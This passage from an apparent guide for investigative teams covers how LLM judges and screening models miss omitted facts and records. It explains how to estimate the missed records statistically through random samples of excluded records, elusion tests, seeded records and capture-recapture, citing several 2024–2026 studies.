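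To test such judges, Fox and colleagues needed notes with a known gap. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as the standard, because all 98 they examined differed from the matching transcripts in ways that mattered. Instead, they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to match, and then removed, added or altered one fact. Removing a fact completely was hard. A panel of models rejected 44% of the attempts, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

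The main test had 293 notes with a missing fact, 202 with an added or altered one, and 112 complete notes. Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of a judge and measured how often each gave the damaged note a lower score than the complete one. Guessing would give 50%. The judges' rates were 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for missing ones.

In real use, nobody has the complete note to compare against. The best of the eight judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact, barely more than the 6.5% of complete notes it flagged. A version that answered yes or no flagged 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones.

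Asking eight times, changing the scoring and having software rewrite the prompt made little difference at these settings. One judge's prompt said that omissions weren't errors, and deleting that didn't help. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, while false alarms stayed at 12%.

Fox and colleagues got better results when they replaced the question "is anything missing?" with many smaller ones. In their first method, a model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It then checked whether the note contained each fact, and the system flagged the note if any critical fact was absent. A second method put a similar procedure into one prompt and let the model reason. This method caught more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, but it returned only a score, whereas the first method identified the missing fact.

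How useful these checks are depends on how much a team learns when one raises no flag. Suppose 300 of 1,000 summaries leave out something important.

| Check | Gaps detected | False alarms | Summaries that pass | Share of those with a gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 1,000 | 30.0% |
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 930 | 29.6% |
| Separate question for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 907 | 24.9% |
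| One prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 846 | 22.4% |

The team learns almost nothing when a summary passes the ordinary judge. Even among summaries that pass the best check, more than one in five are missing information.

The way the system combined its answers also affected how many gaps it caught. With about 38 facts per note, one missing fact hardly changes the average. Notes with a gap covered 92.9% of the facts, compared with 95.3% for notes without one. At the same false-alarm rate, a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% of the gaps, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%. A team that scores its summaries for "completeness" should look at the individual missing facts before the score.

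When the note repeated the missing fact in another section, the first method caught none of the 57 cases and the second caught four. Asking about each fact made the first method worse at noticing invented facts, so a team needs a separate check for those. On 261 notes from commercial products, false alarms rose to 22% for the first method and 44% for the second, partly because real notes tend to have many small gaps. Anyone using such a check has to set the cutoff again on their own material.

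Most of the judges ran on one model from OpenAI's GPT family, without reasoning. Adding reasoning helped some prompts detect missing facts, but it also improved the detection of added facts, so the difference between the two remained. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a plain prompt, flagging about 20% of the notes with a gap and 2% of the complete ones. It too was much better at spotting added facts than missing ones. Fox's company uses one of the judges that did poorly, so the negative results don't help promote it, but the two methods that worked in the study are also the company's.

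### What readers notice

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions and roughly the same share of planted factual errors. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found about half of the omissions, and another in which radiologists looking for missing words found between 42% and 92% of them. The three tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

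A physician can notice a missing warning because they know what a message about that drug should contain. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studied readers who knew even more, scientists who checked a model's answers about their own papers. In one case, the model described how engineers had tested an array of microphones. The expert called the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, the source of most of what the engineers learned.

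In a second round, ten other scientists noticed wrong and incomplete answers without help. A list of 20 error types seemed to help them find subtler problems, such as invented details and bad citations. These scientists could recognize a gap because they remembered what belonged there, but someone who has read only the 20,000 flagged records has no such memory of the other 980,000.

A team can use what its members know if it asks them early. A reporter who has covered an agency for years might expect to see the 2019 audit, a certain contractor and emails from the deputy director. If the reporter writes this down before opening the flagged pile, a colleague can look into why the deputy's emails are missing. After two weeks with the pile, the reporter may start to see its contents as a natural picture of the agency.

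In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied how an automated aid changes what people watch for. Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions, and others without one. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better on the monitoring task.

In the experiment, people made errors of omission when they missed an event because the computer hadn't alerted them to it. They made errors of commission when they followed a wrong recommendation even though their training and other fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Researchers call the tendency to make both kinds of error automation bias.

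Both errors have counterparts in triage. A reader may accept a record as relevant because the model flagged it, or assume that the unflagged records contain nothing important. The first error seems easier to resist. The junior reviewers in the opioid study didn't accept everything the software suggested.

The second error is probably harder to avoid in triage than in the flight simulator. Participants in the simulator could have noticed the event by looking at their own instruments, but a triage team would have to open records that the model has given it no reason to open. Document review is very different from flying a simulator, though, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many relevant records such a team would miss.

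### When the model reports that it found everything

Readers would have less to worry about if a model could detect when its evidence was complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) tested this with questions such as whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The model received a list of titles, none of which contained the phrase. The right answer was "no" if the list was the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if the same titles were only the top 20 search results or only the papers from the main program.

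Models from three families usually recognized a complete list, but they tended to treat a partial list as complete too when the wording didn't make it obvious that items were missing. Changing the prompt mostly replaced one error with another. A model that stopped giving unjustified "no" answers began answering "unknown" when the list was complete. The problem persisted with real conference proceedings and drug labels.

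A search agent that has read only some of the matching pages is in the same position as the model with 20 results. It may report that the files contain no payments without accounting for the pages it hasn't read, and asking "are you sure?" doesn't give it any new pages.

A model can label all one million records and still get some labels wrong. Its conclusion that there are no other relevant records is based on the 980,000 it labeled irrelevant, including 2,000 that are actually relevant.

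### Asking questions that can reveal a gap

A request such as "list every email in this folder that mentions a payment" leaves the model to decide which emails to consider. The team should instead ask the model about each email separately and have a program collect the matches. If the criterion is a simple rule on structured data, such as whether a contract's price rose by more than 25%, the model can write the search and a program can run it.

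Separate requests cost more because each one repeats the instruction, so teams often put several records into one request. The model should then return an answer for every file name, and a program should check that none is missing. The team can also measure how many relevant records it loses by batching. Suppose that out of 100 relevant test records, the model finds 90 when it judges them separately and 78 when it judges them in batches of 50. At those rates, batching would miss about 1,440 more of the team's 12,000 relevant records than separate requests would.

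Summaries need checking against the source. Someone who reads only the summary of a 40-page contract can judge whether it is clear and consistent, but can't see that it leaves out a side payment on page 38. The checker should list the contract's important terms before reading the summary, then look for each one in it. A model can do both steps if it makes the list in a separate request. Comparing two summaries is a much weaker check, since both may leave out the payment.

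The team can use the same approach to find missing records if it has an independent list of what should exist. If an agency's ledger lists 40 payments to a school and the flagged records include invoices for 31 of them, the team knows which nine invoices to look for. They may be among the excluded records, or the agency may never have released them. This won't reveal payments that nobody entered in the ledger. To look for those, the team still has to read a random sample of what the model excluded.

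## Sampling the excluded records to estimate what was missed

A random sample of 1,500 excluded records takes one person about 25 hours to read, and lets the team put a number on its omissions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze everything that decides whether a person sees a record, including the instruction, the model, the cutoff and the duplicate filter. Write down how many records to sample and what result would be good enough.
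2. List all the excluded records and let a random number generator pick from the list. Files that produced no text belong on it too, since nobody has read those either.
3. Shuffle the picked records with some flagged ones, hide the model's labels, and have someone label each record as relevant or not.
4. Calculate the largest number of omissions that fits the result.
5. Compare that number with the target. Then stop, read more, or revise the instruction and start again with a new sample.

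The person reviewing the sample should open the original file, because a badly scanned page will look as irrelevant to someone who sees only the extracted text as it did to the model. If a sampled file won't open, the cautious choice is to count it as relevant.

### Why labels on flagged records aren't enough

The team has already labeled thousands of flagged records, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that such labels can't put an upper limit on the number of omissions.

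Suppose a method uses only the labels on flagged records to set an upper limit on omissions, and that limit is right at least 95% of the time for any collection. A second collection could have the same records and the same labels on the flagged ones, but with all 980,000 excluded records relevant. The method would have the same input for both collections, so it would give the same limit. That limit has to be 980,000 to be right about the second collection, so it would tell the team only that the omissions can't outnumber the excluded records, which the team already knew.

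The second collection, in which every excluded lunch invitation is evidence of bribery, is absurd. But the team can rule it out only by assuming something about the excluded records, and labeling more of the flagged records won't show whether that assumption is true. The proof still holds if the method can use the full text of every excluded record, as long as nobody has labeled any of them.

### What an empty sample shows

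Suppose a share *p* of the excluded records is relevant. One randomly chosen record is irrelevant with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all irrelevant with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the sample contains no relevant record, the 95% limit is the largest *p* for which this would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit is therefore about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,500 records, the exact formula gives 0.1995% and the rule of three gives 0.2%.

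The team has 980,000 excluded records. If a random sample of 1,500 contains no relevant records, the team can be 95% confident that it wrongly excluded no more than about 1,955. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and there may be no omissions at all. If there were more than 1,955, fewer than one such sample in 20 would contain no relevant records.

How good this result is depends on how many relevant records the team has found. If the team has found 10,000, recall is at least 10,000 / 11,955, or about 84%. If it has found only 500, recall could be as low as 500 / 2,455, or about 20%.

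| Sample size, none relevant | Most omissions | Lowest recall if 10,000 found | Lowest recall if 500 found | Reading time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 9,737 | 51% | 5% | 5 hours |
| 1,500 | 1,955 | 84% | 20% | 25 hours |
| 6,000 | 489 | 95% | 51% | 100 hours |

Lawyers often ask for a sample with "a 2% margin of error", which requires about 2,400 records. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn that people misread this figure. The 2% is a percentage of the whole pile, not of the relevant records in it. For the team, 2% of the pile is 19,600 records, more than all the relevant records in the collection. When relevant records are rare, the actual margin is usually much smaller, but nobody can calculate it until someone has read the sample.

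Published limits also differ slightly, which can confuse comparisons. For an empty sample of 1,600, Grossman and Cormack give 0.23%, while the formula above gives 0.19%, because they use a two-sided interval, which works out at about 3.7/*n*. Either interval is fine if the team says which one it used.

### When the sample contains relevant records

This team's excluded pile holds 2,000 relevant records, although the team doesn't know that. A random sample of 1,500 excluded records would contain about three of them on average, and fewer than 5% of such samples would contain none.

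When a sample contains *k* relevant records, the limit is the largest *p* for which the chance of finding *k* or fewer is at least 5%. Statistics programs can calculate this limit, usually under the name Clopper–Pearson. The table assumes the team has found 10,000 relevant records.

| Relevant records in a sample of 1,500 | Best estimate of omissions | Most omissions | Lowest recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
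| 0 | 0 | 1,955 | 84% |
| 1 | 653 | 3,100 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,307 | 4,110 | 71% |
| 3 | 1,960 | 5,060 | 66% |

With three relevant records in the sample, the best estimate of recall is 84%, and the true figure is 83%. But the team can claim with 95% confidence only that recall is at least 66%. To claim at least 80%, it would typically have to read about 27,000 excluded records, more than the flagged pile contains.

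A bad selection is much easier to catch. If the excluded pile held 30,000 relevant records, for a recall of 25%, a sample of 1,500 would contain about 46 of them. Even a sample of 300 would probably contain about nine, enough to show the team within a day or two that something was badly wrong. I'd use a small audit to check for severe failures, but I'd want a large one to support a precise recall figure.

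### Ruling out the last few omissions

A journalist may care less about recall than about whether one decisive record was excluded, and random sampling is a poor way to find that out.

Suppose *m* relevant records are hidden among *N*₀ excluded ones. A random sample of *n* misses all of them with a probability of at most (1 − *n*/*N*₀)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample needed to rule out *m* or more omissions, assuming the sample turns out to be empty:

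*n* = *N*₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/*m*))

| To rule out this many omissions or more | Excluded records to read | Reading time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 49 hours |
| 100 | 28,900 | 480 hours |
| 10 | 254,000 | 4,200 hours |
| 1 | 931,000 | 15,500 hours |

Ruling out ten or more omissions would take the four team members about six months of full-time work. Ruling out even one would require reading 95% of the excluded records, which would still leave a 5% chance that a single omission is among the unread ones.

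Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that every valid audit needs on the order of *N*₀/*m* labels, so a cleverer method of choosing what to read can't help much. If *m* random records in a pile with no relevant records were made relevant, an auditor who reads *T* records would find at least one of them with a probability of at most *m* × *T*/*N*₀. If the auditor finds none, the records read look the same as they would in the original pile, so the auditor will pass this pile too. To make such mistakes rare, the auditor must read a number of records that is a large fraction of *N*₀/*m*.

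For ten omissions, *N*₀/*m* is 98,000. An audit that wrongly passes a pile at most 5% of the time, and passes a clean one at least 95% of the time, has to check at least 88,200 excluded records on average. The simple random sample needs 254,000, and no method could reduce that by more than about two-thirds. This limit holds even if the auditor uses the records already checked to choose the next one and has read the whole flagged pile.

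The theorem is about guarantees that hold wherever the omissions are. A team can find an omitted record in an afternoon by guessing well about where to look. But if it finds none there, it can't conclude that the rest of the excluded records contain none.

### Estimating both sides

So far the calculation has treated the 10,000 found records as an exact count, which is reasonable if careful people have read all 20,000 flagged records. If they have read only some, the team also needs a range for the number found.

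Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine two random samples, one from each pile. If *F* is the lower limit on relevant records in the flagged pile and *M* is the upper limit on those in the excluded pile, then:

recall ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For 95% confidence overall, each limit can be wrong only 2.5% of the time. Suppose 200 of 400 records sampled from the flagged pile are relevant, and none of 1,500 sampled from the excluded pile are. The flagged pile then contains at least about 9,000 relevant records and the excluded pile at most about 2,407, so recall is at least 79%, compared with 84% when the team knew the exact number of relevant flagged records. If the excluded sample contains three relevant records, the lower limit on recall drops to 61%.

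The team can split the allowed chance of error unevenly between the two piles, as long as it chooses the split before seeing any labels. Allowing a 4% chance of error for the excluded pile and 1% for the flagged pile raises the 79% to about 81%.

Reading the whole flagged pile matters more when few of its records are relevant. Suppose only 10 of the 400 sampled flagged records are relevant. The best estimate is that the pile contains 500 relevant records, but the lower limit is about 240. Even if the excluded sample contains no relevant records, this guarantees only that recall is at least 9%.

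These methods work better when relevant records are common. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. A sample of 500 flagged sentences contains 100 relevant ones, and a sample of 300 excluded sentences contains none. Those 800 labels guarantee a recall of at least 85%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would lower the guaranteed recall to 79%.

The team could also draw a single sample from the whole collection, as Redgrave did with the opioid files, and check what share of the relevant records in it the model had flagged. But relevant records are much rarer in the team's collection than in the opioid files, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 12, of which the model would have flagged about 10. The 95% interval for recall would run from 52% to 98%, which is too wide to justify reading 1,000 records. Sampling the flagged and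 excluded records separately avoids this problem for the flagged records, half of which are relevant.

### The trouble with elusion tests

Lawyers often check a review with an elusion test. They sample the documents that nobody reviewed, estimate how many of those documents are relevant, and compare this with the number that reviewers marked as relevant. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains that this calculation assumes reviewers were right about every document they accepted and every one they rejected.

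Suppose the team's readers accepted 10,000 of the flagged records and rejected the other 10,000. The team then gives an independent reader a shuffled sample from three groups, using the sizes Grossman and Cormack recommend.

| Group | Records | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged and accepted | 10,000 | 400 | 360 | 9,000 |
| Flagged but rejected | 10,000 | 400 | 40 | 1,000 |
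| Excluded | 980,000 | 1,600 | 3 | 1,838 |

An elusion test uses only the bottom row and gives a recall of 10,000 / 11,838, or 84%. But the readers rejected about 1,000 relevant records and accepted about 1,000 irrelevant ones, so the recall of the whole review is 9,000 / 11,838, or 76%. Both figures are rough, because finding three relevant records in a sample of 1,600 is consistent with anywhere from about 380 to 5,400 missed records.

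In a more extreme invented example from ACEDS, with five million documents, the same correction cuts recall from 76% to 37%. Most of the drop comes from 750,000 documents that reviewers had rejected, 40% of which the blind check finds relevant. That error rate seems high, but wrong rejections also explain most of the gap between 100% and 64% in the opioid study.

Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised plaintiffs in two cases where courts rejected elusion-only testing. That gives him an interest in stricter checks, but the article's arithmetic is correct.

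### Ten barristers and two ways of testing

The best evidence on elusion tests comes from an Irish lawsuit over the collapse of a large insurance company, with about $1 billion at stake. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes how ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for material on ten broad subjects. They worked in pairs and covered every subject twice, once with Grossman and Cormack's active-learning software and once with a leading commercial product. They left a gap between the two rounds so that they would remember less. They stopped when fewer than 5% of the documents in three successive batches of 200 were relevant.

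An independent reviewer then labeled a mixed sample without knowing how the barristers had marked each document. For the commercial product, the researchers also ran the elusion test its maker recommended, once with the barristers who had done the review and once with a different pair.

Harbison, Grossman and colleagues report the results for the commercial product in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*. Six subjects had both kinds of test.

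| Subject | Recall, blind sample | Recall, elusion test by the same pair | Recall, elusion test by another pair |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

On average, recall was 57% by the blind sample and about 70% by either elusion test. (ACEDS gives somewhat different figures from the companion paper, such as 55% against 91% where this table has 59% against 91%, and lists only cases where the elusion figure was higher.) The elusion tests also disagreed with each other, so a team could have passed or failed the same review depending on who labeled the sample. On subject 9 they gave 91% and 40%, and on subject 10, which had no blind test, they gave 89% and 15%.

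Harbison and colleagues think the main cause is that people labeling an elusion sample know where it came from. Every document they mark as relevant lowers the recall score, so they apply a stricter standard than they did in the review, perhaps without noticing. In an extreme example, Subject 6, the definition was vague enough that the barristers could justify rejecting practically everything in the sample, and the two tests gave recalls of 98% and 100%.

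The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't separate it from other causes. The blind test also counted documents that the barristers had wrongly rejected and relevant ones that only the other software had found. Both would lower recall even if everyone applied the same standard throughout. Using a different pair of barristers didn't reliably fix the elusion test. That could mean that knowing the documents were discards matters more than wanting to protect one's own work, or just that barristers disagree.

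Grossman and Cormack cite earlier experiments in which assessors' labels changed with the group a document came from or with the order of the documents. Hiding this information takes little effort, so the team can do it without first knowing how large the effect is. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that a recall estimate is valid only if the labels behind it are independent of the review being tested. The person who labels the team's sample therefore shouldn't have written the instruction or read the flagged pile.

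Shuffling matters even when the labeler has no stake in the result. A labeler who gets 1,500 excluded records will soon notice that almost all are irrelevant, and may stop reading closely by the 600th. Mixing in 800 flagged records, half of them relevant, gives the labeler a reason to stay alert. Harbison and colleagues had the impression that reviewers were more willing to mark borderline documents relevant when their batches contained many relevant ones. In a shuffled sample, any such effect applies to both flagged and excluded records.

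### When the labels are wrong

The formulas assume that the person labeling the sample is always right. When relevant records are rare, even a small error rate can distort the estimate badly.

Suppose a reader wrongly marks only one irrelevant record in 200 as relevant. In a sample of 1,500 excluded records, that adds seven or eight false positives to the three relevant records. The estimate of omissions rises from about 2,000 to about 6,900, and estimated recall falls from 84% to 59%.

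Overlooking relevant records has the opposite effect and is more dangerous, because it makes the selection look better than it is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for it by dividing the upper limit on omissions by the share of relevant records the reader can be expected to recognize. If that share is 70%, a sample of 1,500 in which the reader finds no relevant records could mean up to 1,955 / 0.7, or about 2,800, omissions, and the lower limit on recall drops from 84% to 78%.

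The 70% is hard to establish because the correction needs a minimum that holds for every kind of relevant record, including oddly worded ones. The team can slip some records it knows to be relevant into the sample and count how many the reader catches, though these may be easier to recognize than real omissions. The correction applies only to the number of omissions. A lower limit on recall also needs an upper limit on false alarms in the flagged pile, because false alarms inflate the number of relevant records found.

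A senior colleague might offer to recheck only the ten or so excluded records that the reader marked as relevant. Like the opioid expert's second look at one kind of file, this could raise the recall estimate but not lower it. The colleague should instead get those ten mixed with perhaps a hundred that the reader rejected, again without labels. Grossman and Cormack suggest having three people label each record and using the majority label, but they say reviews rarely do this.

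Reviewers sometimes disagree without anyone having made a mistake. In the Irish case, four barristers with the same briefing worked through one subject at about the same pace, and the software gave them documents from the same stage of the search. In their 35th batches, they marked 3%, 25%, 59% and 100% of the documents as relevant. Harbison and colleagues found that in many such cases the outlier wasn't strictly wrong but had come to understand relevance differently. Agreement between pairs ranged from 56% to 97%, depending on the subject.

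If a lenient reader labels the selected records and a strict one labels the excluded records, the recall estimate will be too high. The same person should therefore label samples from both groups. If the work has to be divided, each reader should get a random mix of records from both groups, and about a tenth of the records should go to two readers so that the team notices when their standards start to differ.

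### Why the team can't reuse the sample

As with the labeled test records, the team can't use an audit sample to test an instruction that it reworded after seeing the results.

Suppose the instruction was worse than the team thought and left 6,000 relevant records in the excluded pile, 60 each of 100 different kinds. A sample of 1,500 might turn up nine, all of different kinds. The team rewrites the instruction to catch those nine kinds, which recovers 540 records, then checks the same sample again and finds no omissions. The formula would give an upper limit of about 1,955 omissions and a recall of at least 84%, but 5,460 omissions remain and recall is actually 66%. A new random sample would probably contain about eight omissions.

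Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply this rule strictly. Even if the team learns only that a version failed, it has learned something about where relevant records are, so it can't use labels that influenced a new version to certify that version. The team can use the old sample for drafting, but it needs a fresh one for the next test.

A team that keeps revising and drawing new samples until one passes also gives itself several chances to pass by luck. If it tests five versions that all miss slightly too many records, each has up to a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes can reach 23%. The team can plan for this by allowing only a 1% chance of error per test, but it then needs about 2,300 empty records each time to reach the limit that 1,500 gave before.

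The same problem arises if the team finds one relevant record in its 1,500, dislikes the result, and then decides to read 1,500 more. The ordinary formula applies only if the labels did not influence the sample size. A rule for extending the sample is legitimate if the team sets it in advance and uses a calculation designed for that rule.

Choosing between versions takes less work if each is a narrower form of the one before. The team could prepare a broad version that sends people every record marked "yes" or "unsure" in either of two runs, a middle version that uses only the first run, and a narrow version that sends only the first run's "yes" records. It would set the largest acceptable number of omissions, then test the versions from broadest to narrowest, stopping when one fails and keeping the last one that passed.

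Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the chance of choosing a version that misses too many records is at most 5%, even though each test is run at the full 5% level. Narrowing a version can only make it miss more records, so the team makes a mistake only if it wrongly passes the first version that misses too many. If even the broad version fails, the team must write a better instruction and draw a new sample.

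## Finding rare records that a random sample will miss

Suppose the excluded pile contains one memo in which an official's assistant explains how the school fees worked. A random sample of 1,500 excluded records has about one chance in 650 of including it. Reading ten times as many records would raise the chance only to 1.5%. To find the memo, the team has to guess where it might be and look there.

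A targeted check can prove that the model missed something, but finding no omissions proves little about the records that weren't checked.

### Reading more of the doubtful records

Some excluded records are more likely than others to be relevant ones that the model missed. They include poor scans, files cut off at the length limit, records that got different answers in two runs, and records unlike any the model flagged. The team can sample these groups more heavily and still estimate the total number of missed records, as long as it draws at random within each group and weights the results. If it reads *n* of a group's *N* records, each relevant one it finds counts as *N*/*n* records in the estimate.

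Suppose 30,000 of the 980,000 excluded records are doubtful in one of these ways, and they include 1,200 of the 2,000 omissions. The team reads 1,000 of the doubtful records and 500 of the other excluded records.

| Group | Records | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Each stands for | Estimated omissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doubtful | 30,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| All others | 950,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,900 | 0 |

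The team has found 40 omissions. A simple random sample of the same size would have found about three. If the team forgot to apply the weights, it would take 40 out of 1,500 as the rate for the whole pile and estimate 26,000 omissions.

The weighted estimate of 1,200 is also wrong, because the other, larger group contains 800 omissions. A sample of 500 from that group will contain none of them about two times in three. If it contains one, the estimate rises to 3,100. The method is right on average, but no single result will be close to the true total of 2,000. Finding no omissions in the sample of 500 is also consistent with up to about 5,700 omissions in the larger group, so the team has found more omissions but has a weaker guarantee.

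If a model labels the sample too, its false alarms will inflate the estimate, just as a human reader's do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that this is hard to correct when the model makes most of its errors on doubtful records, because error rates measured on ordinary records won't apply to them.

### A review that rechecked its rejections

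*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a search for omissions. The researchers were reviewing studies of the heat that buildings, vehicles, industry and people release in cities. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, screened the titles and abstracts of 3,035 records and gave a confidence level with each decision. It recommended rejecting 2,522. People checked the 25 low-confidence rejections, which left 2,497 that nobody had reviewed.

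The researchers first ran the same model over those 2,497 records again, with the same rules. This time it picked out 154 for another look. Of these, 28 met the inclusion criteria, and 25 were still included after someone assessed the full text.

The researchers then drew a random sample of 150 (6.4%) from the remaining 2,343 papers. It contained 90 high-confidence rejections and 60 medium-confidence ones, and none proved relevant. But nine of the medium-confidence papers had looked promising enough to need a full-text check, so the researchers went through the rest of the medium-confidence rejections. They found 26 candidates and kept 12, which means the sample had missed at least 12 relevant papers.

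This was not especially bad luck. Li and colleagues don't give the sizes of the two groups, but they say they sampled a larger fraction of the medium-confidence group, so that group had at most 937 records and the high-confidence group had at least 1,406. If 12 of 937 records were relevant papers, a sample of 60 would miss them all about 45% of the time.

The researchers accepted the high-confidence rejections without further review because a sample of 90 contained no relevant papers, which implied that no more than about 4% of the group was relevant. But 4% of the group is roughly 55 to 95 papers. If this group also contained 12 relevant papers, a sample of 90 would have missed all of them between 45% and 62% of the time. High-confidence rejections probably do include fewer relevant papers, but the sample is too small to show it.

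The researchers found 47 more papers by following the reference lists of papers already accepted, and 37 by rechecking the model's rejections. They followed the references because older studies often describe the subject in different words, so a keyword search misses them. Rechecking the rejections can't find these studies because they never reached the model.

The search itself may have missed other records. A broad trial version returned 2,425 extra records, about 80% of them irrelevant, and the researchers narrowed it until the extra terms added only 220. If the 80% figure is accurate, the narrowing dropped at least 265 records that they had not judged irrelevant. They may have recovered some of these through the reference lists.

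After these steps, the collection had 580 papers. The researchers then removed seven that lacked usable text and added four others, for a final total of 577.

### Seeded records

A seeded record is one the team already knows is relevant and tracks through the process to see whether the system finds it. Suppose the team uses 60 seeded records and the model flags 54. Measured recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 96%. If the seeds resemble the real relevant records and the system has found 10,000 of those, this interval implies that it missed between about 390 and 2,600 others.

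Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the calculation is valid only if the test records are a random draw from all relevant records, including the ones the model missed. Relevant records from the flagged pile don't qualify, because the model has already found them all. Collecting 60 relevant records by random reading would take about 83 hours.

Most teams will therefore write seeds or borrow them from old cases, and these are likely to be easier to find. Someone inventing a bribery memo knows what it is supposed to show and tends to make that clear. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examines why models rejected papers that researchers had kept in six software engineering reviews. Often the abstract never used the obvious term, or the model read a key term too narrowly. In a review of time pressure in software development, one model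 did not count security audits as software development. In another case, both models rejected a paper that mentioned time pressure only in one vague sentence, and few people would think to write a seed like that.

Suppose 80% of the team's relevant records are plainly worded and the model finds 95% of those, while the other 20% are veiled and it finds 35%. Overall recall is 83%. If only one seed in ten is veiled, the model will on average find 89% of the seeds, or about 53 of 60. That is close to the 54 in the example, and the team would overestimate the model's recall.

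Real records that surfaced through a tip, a lawsuit or a source make better seeds, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to be found. Someone who hasn't read the instruction should choose the seeds. They should go through every step that other records do, so a letter should go in as a scan, not clean text. If the team uses invented records, it has to keep a list of them and remove them before anyone draws conclusions, since a fake bribery memo could otherwise end up in a story.

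Seeds are better at revealing a particular failure than at measuring recall. If the model misses six of the 60 seeds, and all six are among the ten handwritten ones, it has found 40% of the handwritten seeds and all of the others. The 40% is a rough estimate, with an interval from 12% to 74%, but it is reason enough to have people read the handwritten records.

### Rewording the instruction, and the records

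The team can also run a second version of the instruction over the excluded records and read whatever it flags. The benefit varies widely. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) reports that clearer criteria raised recall only slightly. It also cites an experiment in which better prompts raised recall by 3.7% to 37.1%, but that experiment used 100 papers chosen because models disagreed about them most.

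A new version should change what counts as relevant, not just swap in synonyms. For example, the team began counting benefits to officials' families as relevant.

The team can also ask the model whether a record shows a benefit to an official and, separately, whether the record is free of any such benefit. If the model answers "no" both times, at least one answer is wrong, and a person should read the record. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this idea in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to find errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of claims such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger". Contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their text answers. The models were consistently wrong about the rest. A model that treats school fees as harmless will also answer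 both of the team's questions consistently, so this check won't find those invoices.

The team can also alter known relevant records. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test that produces variants of such records with paraphrases, misspellings or simulated scanning errors. If the team picks one variant at random for each of 300 records and the model flags all 300, the team can be 97.5% confident that the model would miss no more than 1.2% of such variants. This result holds only for the kinds of change the team tried, and the 300 records again have to be a random draw from all relevant ones. Without a random draw, the test can still quickly show whether, for example, a few garbled letters in a name make the model reject an invoice.

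### Estimating what two readers both missed

If two readers search the same collection separately, the overlap between their finds gives an estimate of how many records both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how software engineers have used the method to estimate the number of defects left after an inspection.

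Suppose one reader finds 400 relevant records, another finds 300, and 240 are on both lists. Together they have seen 400 + 300 − 240 = 460. The first reader found 240 of the second reader's 300, or 80%. If those 300 are a fair sample of all relevant records, the first reader's 400 are 80% of the total, which makes the total 500:

total = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500

That leaves an estimated 40 records that neither reader found. Chapman's version of the formula, which works better for small counts, gives nearly the same total: 401 × 301 / 241 − 1 = 499.8.

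*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in Gaza, lists four assumptions behind the simple formula. The collection must not change between the two searches. Every record must have the same nonzero chance of being found. One reader's finds must not affect the other's. The team must be able to tell when both readers have found the same record.

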